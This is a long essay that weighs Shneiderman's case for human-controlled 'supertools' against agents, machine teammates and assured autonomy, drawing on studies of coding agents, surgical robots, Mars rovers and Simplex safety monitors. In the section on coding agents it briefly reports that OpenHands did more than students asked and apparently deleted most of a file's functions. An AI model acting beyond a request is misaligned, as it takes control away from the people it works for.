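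One answer is to let the AI generate the controls. *Dynamic Prompt Middleware* (2024) describes a system for generating explanations that reads the user's prompt, offers options that fit it, and rewrites its answer whenever the user changes an option. Microsoft, which offers such controls under the name Promptions, reports that study participants preferred them to fixed ones and found them more effective for managing the AI's output. Many of those with fixed controls said they still needed more control. These findings support the part of Shneiderman's proposal that adapts panels to the user, and count against relying on one general menu.

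Shneiderman's paper also quotes an objection from Chirag Shah, an information scientist he had been corresponding with. Shneiderman had written that any computing machine "is just a tool (or a supertool)". Shah agreed that this correctly describes what AI is, but thought it might understate the practical stakes. He thinks AI systems, unlike a hammer, change what their users believe they know, weaken their motivation to learn, and blur who deserves credit for knowledge, because companies deploy these systems as if they had agency. He added that "supertool" captures this well and he wished he had used the word himself.

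Shah's objection is more serious for the control panel than his polite ending suggests. If a student asks why prices rose last year and ticks "academic" and "concise", the panel will change how the answer reads but won't help the student judge whether it is right, and an academic tone may make a wrong answer more convincing. Controls over sources, or a way to compare conflicting explanations, would address Shah's concern more directly. He proposed a competition to build a search interface that is useful and measurably better for learning than a blank prompt.

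### Steering compared with delegating

*DirectGPT* (Masson, Malacria and colleagues, 2023) tested direct manipulation itself, comparing a copy of ChatGPT with a version that let people point at what they wanted to change. A user could select a word, type "synonym" and press enter. The system prompted the model to rewrite only the selected word, so the rest of the text couldn't change. It also saved the command as a reusable button and had an ordinary undo function.

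Twelve people, all of whom had used ChatGPT and had some programming experience, edited stories, computer code and simple drawings. Each used both DirectGPT and the ChatGPT copy, which relied on plain prompting, for a total of 288 tasks. Tasks took an average of 56 seconds with DirectGPT and 1 minute 57 seconds with the copy. People reached the three-minute limit in 8 percent of tasks with DirectGPT and 35 percent with the copy. On a standard usability questionnaire, DirectGPT scored 92 out of 100 and the copy scored 53.

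Both versions used the same model, GPT-3.5, so the interface explains the difference. However, three-quarters of the tasks were local edits, such as recoloring three shapes, which suit pointing especially well. For code, people worked faster with DirectGPT, but their results weren't clearly closer to the target. Newer models follow written instructions much better than GPT-3.5, so the gap may now be smaller.

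More recent experiments compare coding assistants, which help a programmer write code, with coding agents, which edit files and run programs by themselves. In *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025), Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues recruited 20 students who regularly used GitHub Copilot and had never used a coding agent. The students worked with Copilot and an agent called OpenHands, spending up to 40 minutes with each. The tasks included analyzing data from the web, adding features to existing software and fixing bugs.

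The solutions were correct in 25 percent of cases with Copilot and 60 percent with the OpenHands agent. Correct solutions took an average of 25.1 minutes of the student's time with Copilot and 12.5 with OpenHands. Including the agent's working time, the OpenHands total was 27.9 minutes, so delegation saved people effort but did not finish the job sooner. The Copilot average is uncertain because it comes from only about five successful students.

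Fifty-five percent of students said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's, although the overall difference narrowly missed statistical significance. One student asked the agent whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file, and if so why. Students got better results with the agent, but they tended to prefer to keep using Copilot.

Chen and colleagues asked people how well they understood the code, whereas Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested people's understanding in *(Im)Paired Programming*. They asked 54 computer science students to build a variation of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Half worked with an agent that edited their files. The rest had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only general examples of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students had 50 minutes and didn't know that a test would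 follow.

Those with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements. But they did worse on 12 questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained and what would happen if a certain line changed. The gap was more than 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call large. Everyone then had 20 minutes to add features with only the chatbot to help. The agent group did slightly better, but this advantage reversed when the researchers adjusted for the better code the group had started with.

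These two experiments show a trade-off, but they don't test a supertool as Shneiderman defines it, with both high automation and high control. Copilot and the restricted chatbot gave people more control partly by automating less. DirectGPT could do as much as plain ChatGPT and changed only how people steered it. A fairer test for coding would give two groups the same agent and let only one group inspect and change the agent's plan at each step.

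Steering can also be slow. In a 2025 experiment by Joel Becker and colleagues, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in large software projects, with or without AI. According to *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), the developers believed that the AI tool Cursor had made them 20 percent more productive, but tasks took 19 percent longer with it. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) adds that the developers used the tool interactively, accepted less than 44 percent of the code it generated, and spent 9 percent of their time cleaning up AI code. The tools of early 2025 were much weaker than today's, so the developers' misjudgment is a more lasting lesson than the slowdown. It supports Shneiderman's old demand that designers measure performance before asking whether people are satisfied.

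### Long jobs that nobody wants to steer

Maes's argument about the car is stronger now that software can do more than suggest films. Some jobs take hours and consist mostly of steps that nobody enjoys or learns much from. For example, a company might need to update an outdated library in 200 programs, run the tests for each one and fix whatever breaks. Direct manipulation helps little here, because quick actions with immediate feedback are useful when each step takes a second, but not when it takes 20 minutes and the person has stepped away.

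The students in the experiment by Chen and colleagues faced a small version of this problem with Copilot, because they had to set up the software environment themselves. This took one of them about eight minutes. OpenHands did it for them. No student completed either of the data-analysis tasks without the agent, so delegating let them finish work they couldn't otherwise have done in the time. In *UX Roundup* (2026), Nielsen, a usability expert, likewise argues that agents expand what people attempt. He adds that agents require more effort from users when delegating, but less during execution.

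Part of the work of delegating is explaining what the agent can't find out for itself. In an observational study by Kumar and colleagues, 19 developers used Cursor on 33 issues from software projects. Some handed over a whole issue at once, while others divided it into smaller tasks. According to the summary in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, the main barrier was that the agent lacked the developers' tacit knowledge, meaning things they knew about a project but hadn't written down. Someone who delegates has to think of this knowledge in advance, whereas someone who steers the agent supplies it along the way, often without noticing.

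Delegation therefore works best when the goal is easy to state and the result is easy to check. The library update is a good candidate, because tests show whether each program still works. Booking a family vacation is a worse one, since the family may not know what it wants until it sees the options. Maes's condition that mistakes do little harm also matters. An agent that renames files in a copy of a project can't do much damage, but one that sends 500 emails has no way to take them back.

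Shneiderman's paper on control panels mostly doesn't cover this kind of work. After his keynote, the search researcher Ryen White wrote to him about AI's growing ability to handle "long-running, complex tasks" and asked how to keep people at the center. Shneiderman quotes the message but offers no design in reply. Ticking boxes for style and format is useful when the answer takes ten seconds, but before a ten-hour job a person would need to set limits, decide when the agent must stop and ask, and choose what it should record. These controls bring the design closer to a control center.

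### Sharing the initiative

Designers can let the user and the agent share the initiative. In 1997 Maes imagined adding an agent to FilmFinder that would highlight the areas of the display where a user was likely to find something good. The user could follow the highlights or ignore them. This is an early example of what Shneiderman now calls a combined design.

Two years later Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, worked out when software should step in. His paper "Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces" describes LookOut, a program that read a person's email and estimated how likely they were to want to schedule a meeting. LookOut could do nothing, ask, or prepare an appointment. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the person or the software can start the next step.

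Horvitz based the choice on expected benefit. In simplified form, let *p* be the probability that the person wants help, *b* the benefit of giving wanted help, and *c* the harm of an unwanted interruption. Acting is better than doing nothing when *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*, which means that *p* is greater than *c* / (*b* + *c*). If the harm of an unwanted appointment window is three times the benefit of a wanted one, LookOut should act only when *p* is above 75 percent. Asking first does less harm if the guess is wrong but also helps less if it is right, so it is usually the best choice when the probability is in the middle.

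The calculation shows why one program can reasonably behave sometimes as an agent and sometimes as a tool. It also depends on numbers that are hard to get. How disruptive an interruption is varies from person to person and from hour to hour, and an overconfident system will act too often. Chen and colleagues recommend mixed initiative for coding agents and suggest that better-calibrated confidence would help. Students had complained that OpenHands did more than they asked and didn't know when to stop.

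Jeffrey Heer, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, focused on what form suggestions should take. His paper "Agency plus automation" (2019) uses examples from data cleaning, charts and translation. Shneiderman praised these ideas in 2020 as automation that supports human control. In data cleaning, an analyst might highlight the area code in one phone number. The software then suggests several ways to extract the area code from every row and previews the results. The analyst can choose a suggestion, edit it or continue by hand. The analyst and the algorithm work with the same list of steps, so the analyst can read and change anything the software proposes.

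This works well when a suggestion is small enough to judge at a glance, but it is harder with a coding agent that changes ten files at once. The agent in the experiment by Balepur and colleagues already showed its edits, summarized them and let students accept or reject them. Students who accepted changes file by file got 78 percent of the comprehension questions right, compared with 62 percent for those who let the changes through automatically. These groups had only seven and six students, and those who reviewed file by file already knew more about web programming. Even they understood their code less well than the average student who had used the chatbot.

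The students who had worked with the chatbot preferred being able to switch between it and a coding agent. When asked to rate their preferences for future tasks from one to five, they gave switching 4.1, the coding agent 3.9, and the chatbot 2.7.

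## Teammates and tele-bots

Chapter 14 of Shneiderman's book covers machines that act in the physical world, such as rescue robots, surgical systems and planetary rovers. Many robotics researchers want these machines to become teammates, but Shneiderman wants them to be tele-bots. He doesn't mind if users call their computers teammates, but he objects when designers base their designs on that idea.

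Much of the support for the teammate idea comes from the work of Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford who showed that people respond socially to computers. Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996), in *Can computers be teammates?*, ran an experiment with 56 people and told some of them that they and their computer depended on each other. These participants saw themselves as the computer's teammates and were more open to its influence. Designers then concluded that because people are willing to treat machines socially, machines should be social. Shneiderman calls this inference "Nass's fallacy". Nass and his colleagues had not asked whether people might perform better with a machine that didn't act like a person.

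### How people and computers differ

Shneiderman bases his case on three differences between people and computers: responsibility, distinctive capabilities and creativity. He holds that only people and their organizations can be responsible for what a machine does.

Shneiderman uses "distinctive capabilities" to mean things that computers have and people lack, such as huge databases, sensors that outdo human senses, and displays that show a great deal at once. For example, software can show a cardiologist a patient's heart in three dimensions, with false color for the volume of blood flow. A human colleague could not convey that in words. Shneiderman fears that designers who set out to build a teammate will copy what people do and leave these capabilities unused.

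Shneiderman's example is the rescue robot that sent its operators text messages about what its camera showed. Suppose a message reads "blocked doorway, no people visible". An operator who could see the picture might notice a shoe under the door, or a crack in the wall above it, that the software had missed or wasn't instructed to look for. The text contains only what the software recognized, and the operator can't check it against the picture.

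Text is sometimes better than video, because it needs far less bandwidth and one operator can't study ten video feeds at once. If Shneiderman describes the project fairly, its mistake was to replace the picture with text. A robot could send a photo with a box drawn around anything that looks like a person. Pointing things out is a useful habit of human colleagues, and this would build it into a tele-bot.

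Of the three differences, the one about creativity has become the least convincing over time. Shneiderman writes that the human operators are "the creative force" in discovery, art and music, and that scientific papers always have human authors, however powerful the instruments.

### Two designs for a search robot

The table applies the five design questions to a robot that searches a collapsed building. The teammate and tele-bot versions could have the same wheels, cameras and software for recognizing people.

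| Question | Built as a teammate | Built as a tele-bot |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal and starts an action? | The team leader assigns the robot part of the building. The robot decides where to look and can propose a change of plan. | The operator chooses each place to search. The robot steers around the rubble on the way. |
| What does the user see? | Reports on what the robot has found and what it will do next | Live video, heat readings and a map |
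| How can the user intervene or undo? | By giving a new instruction or negotiating over the plan | By stopping the robot, redrawing its path or taking the controls |
| Who answers for failure? | The rescue organization, though the team may blame the robot | The operator and the rescue organization |
| What is measured as success? | How well the whole team searches, including the time it spends on coordination | How quickly and accurately the operator covers the building |

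Neither a robot teammate nor a tele-bot has a real undo function. A robot can't restore a wall it has knocked down the way photo-editing software can restore a hand deleted from a picture, so people need to catch mistakes before the robot moves or while it can still stop.

A teammate seems better when the radio link is poor or one person has to manage several robots. A tele-bot is better when the operator knows things about the building that would take too long to explain. A rescue team might want to switch between the two during a single search.

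### The da Vinci surgical system

The da Vinci, which surgeons use to operate through small incisions, is one of Shneiderman's main examples of a good tele-bot. Its American maker, Intuitive, agrees with him that the surgeon is in charge, and states in *About da Vinci Systems* that "Robots don't perform surgery".

The surgeon sits at a console and uses hand controls to move tiny instruments inside the patient. The instruments follow each hand movement in real time and move like a human hand, but with a greater range. The machine does little by itself and doesn't decide where to cut. Robert Merritt, a thoracic surgeon at Ohio State, says the newest model, the da Vinci 5, has better tremor control and alerts surgeons when they put too much force on tissue.

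The robot's feedback to the surgeon has improved more than what it does on its own. Earlier models provided a magnified three-dimensional view, but surgeons had to judge by eye how hard they were pulling. Engineers had wanted to provide a sense of touch from the start, but the sensors weren't good enough. In the da Vinci 5, sensors near the tip of an instrument measure the push and pull on tissue, and the hand controls reproduce it, according to Intuitive's *Force Feedback*. Surgeons can also follow the forces on a live display, says Intuitive (2026), which announced European clearance for the new instruments in September.

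Intuitive reports that surgeons apply up to 43 percent less force to tissue with this feedback, but that figure doesn't measure how well patients recover. The company also warns surgeons not to use the force-feedback needle driver, a stitching instrument, in hysterectomies or operations to remove fibroids, because of a risk of bleeding that could put patients back in the hospital.

The da Vinci is a better example of human control than of high automation. According to a form published by the FDA, the American regulator of medical devices, its purpose is to "assist in the accurate control" of surgical instruments. A surgeon who commands every movement doesn't face the harder problem of staying in charge of a machine that makes choices. Surgeons may face that problem later. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* that a robot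 has already completed a complex procedure on experimental tissue.

### The Mars rovers

NASA's Mars rovers are a stronger test because nobody can steer them in real time. A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so a driver would see a cliff too late to stop. Shneiderman still counts the rovers as tele-bots and praises them for combining high levels of human control and automation.

The current rover, Perseverance, landed in 2021. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) operates it from California. Human planners study images and data on the terrain and mark a route with waypoints, usually no more than 100 meters apart. They also draw areas that the rover must stay inside or avoid. The rover then drives alone. Its software looks up to 15 meters ahead, compares possible paths, and checks the ground under each wheel separately, as JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll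 for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025) explains. After the drive, the planners receive images and data on where the rover went, how much its wheels slipped and, if it stopped early, why.

By October 11, 2026, Perseverance had driven 45.22 kilometers, farther than any other vehicle on another world. It used its navigation system, AutoNav, to evaluate the terrain for more than 90 percent of that distance, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026). The figure for Opportunity, the previous record holder, was about 5 percent.

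*Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) divides the distance Perseverance had driven up to December 2025 by driving mode. The rover covered 75 percent of it in the mode where it steers around hazards by itself. For another 23 percent, it followed the path sent from Earth and ignored the results of any image processing. It covered less than 1 percent in a third mode, where it stops at an obstacle and doesn't look for a way around. The 90 percent figure therefore seems to include some driving where the software examined the ground but people had fixed the path. Even so, 75 percent is a large share for a machine that Shneiderman calls human-controlled.

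The rover also controls more of its daily schedule than it did when his book came out. Until October 2023, a team on Earth set the times of its activities in advance. Since then, software called On Board Planner has adjusted the schedule to Martian conditions and to how long each activity actually takes (Chien, Francis and Gaines, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, 2026). The software raised the rover's scientific productivity by more than 10 percent, according to Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026).

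People matter most when the automation meets something its designers didn't expect. In late 2024 Perseverance was climbing toward Lookout Hill, where the ground was so featureless that the software often couldn't measure the rover's movement by comparing images, and two drives ended early. The planners then disabled the usual protection, which stops the rover after such failures, and required one successful measurement every 20 meters. They knew from the mechanical design that the rover could free itself even after spinning its wheels for that distance, and the ground was firm. On the next drive, the measurements kept failing for the first 26 meters and then recovered.

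The planners could do this because they had detailed data from the failed drives and could change a specific setting. If the rover had only reported that it was "having trouble seeing", they would have had much less to work with. This supports Shneiderman's emphasis on giving operators rich information. But such control takes a lot of labor, since the team that drives and maintains the rover has had up to 60 engineers.

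### Routes planned by Claude

In December 2025, JPL gave part of its route planners' job to Claude, a generative AI model made by Anthropic. Perseverance drove 210 meters on December 8 and 246 meters on December 10 along routes planned with Claude. JPL says in *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) that the AI created a route "without the input of human route planners".

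Humans had more input than that suggests. JPL engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. Claude analyzed overhead images, joined ten-meter segments into a route, revised its waypoints and wrote the commands in the rover's own programming language. Engineers ran the plan through a simulation that checked more than 500,000 variables, then made some minor changes. For instance, the drivers divided the route more finely at one narrow corridor, because ground-level photos that Claude hadn't received gave a clearer view of sand ripples on both sides.

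NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI* shows that human drivers also set the first stretch of the December 10 drive, using the rover's own pictures. The rover's self-driving software could choose paths only inside marked zones. So Claude drafted most of the route, people corrected it, and the rover worked out the exact path as it drove.

This makes the rover harder to classify. Claude did work that a human colleague normally does, but it didn't help decide where the mission should go or why. The engineers used it more like an agent, delegating a task and checking the result. The rover remained a tele-bot, since people could still inspect and change every command before sending it.

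The engineers estimate that using Claude this way will halve the time needed to plan a route. Anthropic also expects operators to spend less time on training. The drivers who dealt with the sand ripples had learned their job by planning routes themselves. If future drivers mostly approve drafts, with less training, they could find it harder to spot a bad one.

### What researchers ask of a machine teammate

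Researchers who study teams of people and machines reply, with good reason, that Shneiderman attacks the wrong idea of a teammate. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004), which predates his book, is the most useful statement of what they want. It starts from how people work together. Team members make what the paper calls a Basic Compact, an often unspoken agreement to work toward shared goals and repair misunderstandings. A member who can't continue has to tell the others.

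Four of the ten challenges describe things that a good tele-bot should do too. The machine has to be predictable, accept direction, make its status and intentions obvious, and help limit the time and effort that coordination takes. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, had earlier reduced the requirements to two: people must be able to see what the automation is doing and will do next, and to redirect it easily when they need to. Shneiderman asks for much the same from what he calls tele-bots.

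The other six challenges go further. A machine teammate would also have to:

- keep to the Basic Compact, which includes giving notice when it can't do its part;
- model what people intend and whether they are in difficulty;
- interpret people's signals, such as a pause or a sudden hurry;
- negotiate goals when the situation changes;
- treat plans as provisional and revise them with others;
- direct people's attention to what matters without flooding them with messages.

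None of this requires a face, a voice or a personality. An aircraft's automation, for example, can compensate for ice that makes one wing lift less than the other. If the crew can't see it doing this, they may learn of the problem only when the automation is close to its limit, and then take over too late. Klein and colleagues want the automation to signal that it is having trouble while the crew still has time to act. An alarm with a fixed threshold isn't enough, because it will usually go off too early or too late.

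Klein and colleagues disagree with Shneiderman about how visible automation should be. The compromise he offered Maes in 1997 kept adaptive algorithms "below the table", whereas they reject the advice to make automation barely noticeable. They want people to have a model of the machine as an agent taking part in the work. Shneiderman's approach is probably right for an autofocus camera, but it could be dangerous for an aircraft that is quietly compensating for ice, unless the interface also shows how hard the automation is working.

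*Coactive Design* (2010) builds on the same tradition. It treats interdependence as the critical feature of design, so designers should ask what each party needs from the other before deciding what to automate. The search robot needs a record of which rooms people have already checked, and the people need to know which rooms the robot couldn't enter. A shared map could meet both needs.

Shneiderman draws on a later paper by Victoria Groom and Nass, who wrote in 2007 that "robots fail as teammates". They argued that calling a robot a teammate leads people to expect it to fill a human role, and that people react badly when it doesn't. This was a striking change of emphasis for Nass. Groom and Nass compared what robots could do with what earlier research on human teams says a good teammate needs, and concluded that people would reject robots because robots lack humanlike mental models and a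 sense of self. The paper is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it makes a prediction about robots in general and did not test teammate robots against tele-bots.

Klein and colleagues agreed with part of this. They wrote that no automation existing or foreseeable at the time could enter fully into the kind of compact that people make. But they thought a machine might become a limited team member, as a young child or a novice can. Whether such a team member is useful depends on the job. A pilot may benefit from a machine that reliably warns when it can't see and hands over control, but not from one that tried to renegotiate the goal during a landing.

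Language models have changed which of the challenges are hard. Machines in 2004 could barely interpret what people said, whereas a current model can discuss a change of plan at length. Predictability has become harder to achieve, because a model can respond differently to two requests that mean the same thing. Klein and colleagues had warned that more adaptable agents might also be less predictable.

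### Whether AI teammates improve performance

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025) reports the best-known recent experiment on this question. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues recruited 776 professionals from research and development and the commercial side of Procter & Gamble, the consumer-goods company. They randomly assigned them to develop product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without a generative AI system. Each pair had one person from each side, and all participants worked on real needs of their own business units.

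Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI produced solutions that were 0.24 standard deviations better, individuals with AI 0.37 better, and pairs with AI 0.39 better. So one person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. Individuals with AI also spent about 16 percent less time than individuals without it. Pairs with AI did only slightly better on average than individuals with AI, but they were more likely to produce solutions in the top tenth.

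AI also reduced a difference between the two professions. Researchers working without it tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff marketable ones, but both groups proposed more balanced ideas when they used it. People who used AI also reported more positive emotions, a benefit that good colleagues can provide too.

But the system was a teammate only in name. After some training, participants typed requests into a chatbot based on GPT-4. It didn't watch the pair's progress, notice when one person was stuck or speak up when the discussion went off course. Of the abilities on Klein and colleagues' list, it could take direction well enough and help revise a plan if asked, but it had little chance to show the others. Dell'Acqua and colleagues showed that AI can provide some of what a colleague does, including expertise from another department. They did not compare an AI designed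 as a teammate with one designed as a tool, and their results support the case for supertools at least as strongly.

In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), Harang Ju and Sinan Aral tested AI agents designed to be closer to teammates, which could send messages and edit work alongside a person. More than 2,000 people created advertisements in a shared online workspace, each paired with either an agent or another person. People with an AI partner produced at least 50% more per person and sent fewer social messages. Their ads had better text, but those made by human pairs had better images. When the researchers ran the ads online, the two groups of ads performed about equally well overall.

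This experiment shows that people can work productively with an AI that acts in the same workspace. It does not show whether the teammate design caused the gain, because nobody in the study used the same model through a row of buttons. People working that way might have produced just as many ads.

Broader evidence is less encouraging about combining people and AI at all. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) analyzed 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came mainly in tasks that required decisions, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Most of these systems were much weaker than today's and simply gave people advice, so the analysis is weak evidence about agents that can negotiate a plan.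 Still, it gives both sides a reason to test the AI working alone as well, a comparison many studies omit.

### Whether people are always the creative force

Shneiderman's claim about creativity reasonably described science in 2022, when telescopes and particle accelerators produced data, and people had the ideas and wrote the papers. He also pointed to users' ability to fix and extend their own tools, and to qualities such as passion, humility and intuition, which he said computers don't readily match.

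A mathematical result from 2026 contradicts the part about discovery. On December 2 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns linear operators, rules that transform a space in a regular way, such as a rotation. An invariant subspace is one that the operator maps into itself, like the axis of a spinning globe. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional separable complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space. The paper constructs an operator that has none. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from the mathematics site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal Anthropic model found the argument, the company's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed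 computer proof checkers.

People built Claude and chose the problem, but Claude is more than an instrument like a telescope, which doesn't supply the central idea of a proof. Human guidance can also be very slight. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that in October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. OpenAI also released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major open question about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof contains a completely new construction. People would readily call that creative if a human mathematician had done it.

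So "always" is wrong, and it is no longer true that people author all scientific papers. A narrower version of Shneiderman's claim holds up better. People posed these problems and decided they were worth solving. OpenAI itself withdrew three of the October manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and Claude isn't answerable for a paper just because it signed it.

These results don't support the teammate metaphor either. A person who submits a problem and receives a proof has delegated the work, so there is little of the joint activity that the ten challenges describe. Mathematics also has an advantage over most team projects because a computer can check every step of a formal proof. No computer can check a new shampoo or the choice of a Martian rock to drill in this way. Perseverance is now heading for an area called Idubi because its science team hopes to find traces of ancient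 hot-water systems there. The team won't know whether that was a good idea until the rover arrives.

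## Assured autonomy and control centers

The third pair concerns machines that do most of their work alone, such as driverless cars and air defense systems. Supporters of assured autonomy look for evidence that such a machine will stay within safe limits, so that nobody has to watch it all the time. Shneiderman wants people to keep watching, with displays and controls that let them correct the machine. In the abstract of his chapter *Assured Autonomy and Control Centers* (2022), he proposes combining the two, with algorithms that provide highly automated features and an interface that supports human oversight. He writes that many NASA, military, industrial and air traffic control centers already work this way.

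### How engineers assure a machine

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, define assurance as justified confidence that a system works as intended, with evidence from its development to back it up. Suppose a company wants to assure a self-driving cart for a warehouse. Its engineers would take four steps:

1. They define the conditions of operation, for example a dry, level floor and speeds up to 4 meters per second. They also set limits, such as never hitting a wall.
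2. They check the cart against those conditions. They prove what they can mathematically and test the rest in simulation and on a real floor.
3. They add a monitor that keeps checking the cart's position, speed and sensors while it works.
4. They add a simple backup controller that takes over when the cart gets close to a limit. It may do nothing except brake.

The first step is harder than it looks. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) points out that an instruction such as "maintain a safe distance" has no exact meaning until someone specifies the context and the uncertainty. *Assured Autonomy* (2020) describes three workshops, beginning in October 2019, at which universities, companies and government agencies were still trying to agree on the goals of the whole field.

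Testing also cannot always confirm that failures are rare enough. In commercial aviation, an "extremely improbable" failure happens no more than once in a billion flight hours, which a hundred aircraft flying nonstop would need more than 1,100 years to accumulate. Mathematical proof can sometimes provide that assurance, but engineers can prove little about how a large neural network will behave. The safety of a machine that relies on AI therefore depends heavily on the monitor and the backup.

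### The Simplex architecture

The best-known arrangement of monitor and backup is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s to let engineers safely test new controllers on critical equipment. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller does the work but has no safety guarantee. A safe controller is simple and predictable, and typically just stops the machine or holds it steady. A monitor selects which of the two is in control.

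The monitor has to switch while the safe controller can still succeed. For the cart, this depends on stopping distance. If the cart is *d* meters from a wall, moves toward it at *v* meters per second and can brake at *a* meters per second squared, the safe controller can stop it in time only if

*d* ≥ *v*² / (2*a*)

The cart is moving at 4 meters per second, and its brakes slow it by 2 meters per second every second, so it needs 4 meters to stop. At 3 meters from the wall, it hasn't crashed yet, but it can no longer avoid crashing. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish allowed states, in which the machine is within its limits now, from safe states, in which the backup can keep it within them. The monitor has to keep the cart inside the smaller set of safe states. If the computer takes a quarter of a second to switch controllers, the cart travels another meter in that time, so the switch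 has to start at least 5 meters from the wall.

This calculation doesn't depend on how the high-performance controller works, so a company can replace the cart's neural network and keep the same monitor and backup without repeating the proof. Hobbs and colleagues caution that engineers still need some confidence in the high-performance controller.

Nesti and colleagues tested the architecture on a pendulum that a motor has to balance upright and on a small rover with a camera and a laser scanner. They ran the neural network and the safety functions in isolated parts of one computer, so that a fault or cyberattack affecting the network would not disable the safety functions. In both machines, the backup helped prevent failures that the network would have caused.

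The US Air Force uses a version of the idea in which the main controller is a human pilot. In May 2016 a student flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a hard turn, and the plane dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor shouted at him over the radio from another aircraft to recover. As the instructor called a third time, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the plane level and pulled it up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

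The requirements for Auto GCAS rank "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. Pilots can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off, and it must not act if a subsystem it depends on has failed. It also waits until an alert pilot would already have pulled up. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary recovery would probably make pilots switch the system off, and they would then lose its protection.

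### Where Simplex breaks

The guarantee holds only while the engineers' model of the machine and its surroundings is accurate. If water on the warehouse floor halves the cart's braking force, the cart needs 8 meters to stop. The monitor will still switch at 5 meters, as designed, and the cart will hit the wall at about 2.8 meters per second.

Errors in perception can be just as serious. Zheng and colleagues give the example of software that leaves a pedestrian out of its description of a scene. Every later check can then be logically correct but rely on an incomplete description. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) tries to address this by applying the architecture to perception.

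When engineers calculate a monitor's limits in advance, the limits tend to be conservative, so the backup often takes over when there is no real danger. Calculating them while the machine runs allows more freedom but may need more computing power than a small device has. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) prepares part of the calculation in advance and finishes it with current data. In three test runs, this method kept a vehicle less than a meter from its intended path, and the backup took over about once per run, for about a second at most.

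Switching can make a machine unstable if the two controllers keep taking over from each other. According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), the backup in the traditional design stays in control once it has taken over, which avoids this problem but leaves the warehouse with a parked cart. Some machines also lack a simple safe action. An airplane can't stop in the air, so its backup might fly circles in a clear area, and a car that stops on a railroad crossing is unsafe. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most checks for self-driving vehicles cover collisions and road boundaries but not whether the vehicle can still finish its trip.

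### How a control center works

In a control center, people do some of the monitor's work and can also change the machines' goals. In a regional power grid's control center, for instance, operators decide which plants should run and how much reserve to keep. Software then adjusts the generators every few seconds. Displays show the power on each line, the expected demand for the next few hours and what would happen if a line failed. An alarm sounds when a line approaches its limit, and an operator can respond by ordering one plant to produce more and another less. The system records every alarm and command so that investigators can later work out what happened.

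Shneiderman says such systems should be comprehensible, predictable and controllable. An automated system is comprehensible if operators can tell what it is doing and why. The Three Mile Island nuclear plant did not meet this standard in 1979, when a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room went out, and the operators concluded that the valve had closed, but the signal meant only that the system had sent the command to close it. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, with nothing to distinguish the important ones.

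A system is predictable if operators know what it will do next, and controllable if they can change that in time. Control takes more than a stop button, because the button doesn't help operators who discover a problem too late. Shneiderman also wants an audit trail, which the HFES review describes as a way for users and others to retrace the steps that led to an error.

Assured autonomy does not require a system to be comprehensible. In a Simplex design, the guarantee holds as long as the monitor and backup work, even if users do not understand the neural network at all. This gives engineers more freedom, but the people around the machine may not know what to do when the guarantee fails.

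| Question | Built for assured autonomy | Built around a control center |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal and starts an action? | Designers or owners set the goal and the limits in advance, and the machine acts within them. | Operators set goals and can change them, while the machines carry out the details. |
| What does the user see? | Often just the result, with a notice if the backup takes over | The current state, a forecast and alerts |
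| How can the user intervene or undo? | The monitor intervenes. Users may have an off switch. | By pausing, redirecting or overriding a machine |
| Who answers for failure? | The company that built the machine and whoever approved it | The operators and the organization that runs the center |
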